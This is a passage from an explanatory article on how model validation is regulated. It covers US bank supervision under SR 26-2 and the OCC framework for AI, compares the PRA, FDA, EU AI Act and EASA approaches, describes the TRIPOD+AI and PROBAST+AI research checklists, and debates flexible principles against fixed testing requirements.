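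The agencies are right that a separate reporting line doesn't guarantee a good review. But an examiner can check a reporting line in minutes, while judging rigour means working through the validation itself. So the change makes more work for examiners as well as giving banks more freedom.

Examiners also have less power to object. The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not result in supervisory criticism, although in a footnote they reserve the right to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC and the FDIC have separately told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, as Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports. Skipping validation is only a process failure until the model loses money, so an examiner may find it hard to raise the problem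 while it is still easy to fix.

### What has followed for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers a tree ensemble that scores loan applicants, but not a generative language model that reads their applications or an agent that acts on the result. The agencies consider these systems too new and fast-changing for the guidance, and expect banks to control them through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on how banks use them. A speaker quoted in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2026) welcomed the exclusion, saying it helps responsible innovation. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must still confront the risks.

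Supervisors have since begun to look at these systems anyway. By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In September, an umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The group's members supervise about 79% of American banks.

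In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework's 16 components include testing, monitoring, vendor risk and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

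The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the parts of the framework closest to validation. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to a system's consequences, how quickly it changes, how much its answers to the same question vary, and how much it depends on models that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. These are considerations for examiners, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A national bank that uses a language model in lending therefore has a better idea of what an examiner may ask, but there is no federal test that the model has to pass.

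### Four other regulators

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) covers similar topics in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems in many fields, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic services.

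| | Tests named | Left to judgement | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, SS1/23 | Independent review, checks that the model runs as designed, performance monitoring, periodic revalidation | Pass marks, and the depth and frequency of checks | The bank's own independent validators, under PRA supervision |
| FDA | Tests on data independent of the training data, under clinically relevant conditions | The accuracy required, the sample size, and usually whether to run a trial | FDA staff, from the manufacturer's evidence, before sale |
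| EU AI Act | Tests before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance | What counts as "appropriate" accuracy | The provider itself for most listed uses, such as credit scoring; an outside body for many regulated products |
| EASA | Independent test data, coverage of the operating conditions, stability and robustness tests, bounds on generalisation error | Numerical targets, according to how serious a failure would be | The applicant, then EASA before certification |

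SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. It is closer to SR 11-7 than to SR 26-2. Banks should have a validation function independent of the developers, and a named senior manager is accountable for model risk. The PRA's suggested monitoring tests include analysis of overrides and parallel outcomes analysis, which compares a model's results before and after adjustments. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that sorts loan applications can count as a model.

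In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice. One is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should consider sources of dependence such as shared patients and sites. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 also recommended reporting results for subgroups, with confidence intervals. Most AI devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which helps explain why so few have been through a registered trial. For later updates, a manufacturer can submit a plan specifying the changes it intends to make and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

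Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the place and setting where people will use the system, and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but Parliament and the member states agreed amendments that year to delay them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A lender that builds its own credit model will then certify its own work, although financial supervisors can investigate afterwards and breaches can bring fines.

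EASA's main document is a concept paper from March 2024 on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as altitude, weather and lighting, and show that their data cover those conditions. They should also provide quantified bounds on the generalisation error. Bounds from training data alone are usually loose for neural networks, so in practice applicants need an independent test set to meet this objective.

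Testing alone, even on a very large test set, can't show that a model meets aviation's strictest target. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 82 years for 10,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. Designers therefore have to add backups and monitors so that no single model's mistake can cause a crash.

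### Reporting standards for research

Many prediction models appear first in medical journals, which rely on reporting standards. TRIPOD+AI, which an international group published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that authors should report, whether they used regression or machine learning. The items include the source of the data, the sample size, the handling of missing values, calibration and the availability of code. Authors fill it in themselves, and journals decide whether to require it. Like REFORMS, its broader counterpart for machine-learning research, it makes a study easier to check but does not ensure that the study's methods are sound. For example, a team can comply by stating that it did no external validation.

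Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to assess a study. They answer 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its evaluation, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. They then judge the quality of the development, the risk of bias in the evaluation, and whether the study applies to their own setting. A hospital could ask a vendor for a TRIPOD+AI report and have its own statistician assess it with PROBAST+AI. Neither tool includes rerunning the code, so the assessment can only be as reliable as the report.

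### Flexible principles or fixed requirements?

One argument for principles over fixed methods is that the right test depends on how the model is used. Random folds suit some data sets but mislead on others, and a sample large enough to estimate the AUC may be too small to assess calibration. A regulator that required one method for all models would often require the wrong one. Detailed guidance can also be applied too rigidly. Orrick reports complaints that banks and examiners, especially at small banks, applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended. In 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

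The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), however, described the 2011 version as still an effective foundation but called for clearer guidance on AI.

The argument for fixed requirements is that developers want their model to pass, and if they may choose the test, the metric and the threshold, they can choose favourable ones without breaking any principle. Fixed requirements also make results comparable, and a small bank or hospital can cite them when a vendor refuses to share information. Some politicians want firmer supervision for similar reasons. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the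 Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the new limits on criticising banks, as these could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a rule can be binding without being specific. The AI Act is law and carries fines, but it doesn't define "appropriate" accuracy, while SR 11-7 was detailed but only guidance. It is too early to judge the American change by its results, since many loans made under SR 26-2 have not had time to default.

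Some requirements seem safe to write into rules because they suit almost any model and cost little: a pass mark written down before the test, test cases that the developers have not used, a record of every attempt, a confidence interval, and notice when the version changes. Banks would still decide how to split their data and how accurate their models must be, the decisions that depend most on how a model is used. Large banks mostly meet these requirements already, so the rules would matter more to smaller buyers, who seldom have the staff to validate a model or the bargaining power to make a vendor explain one.
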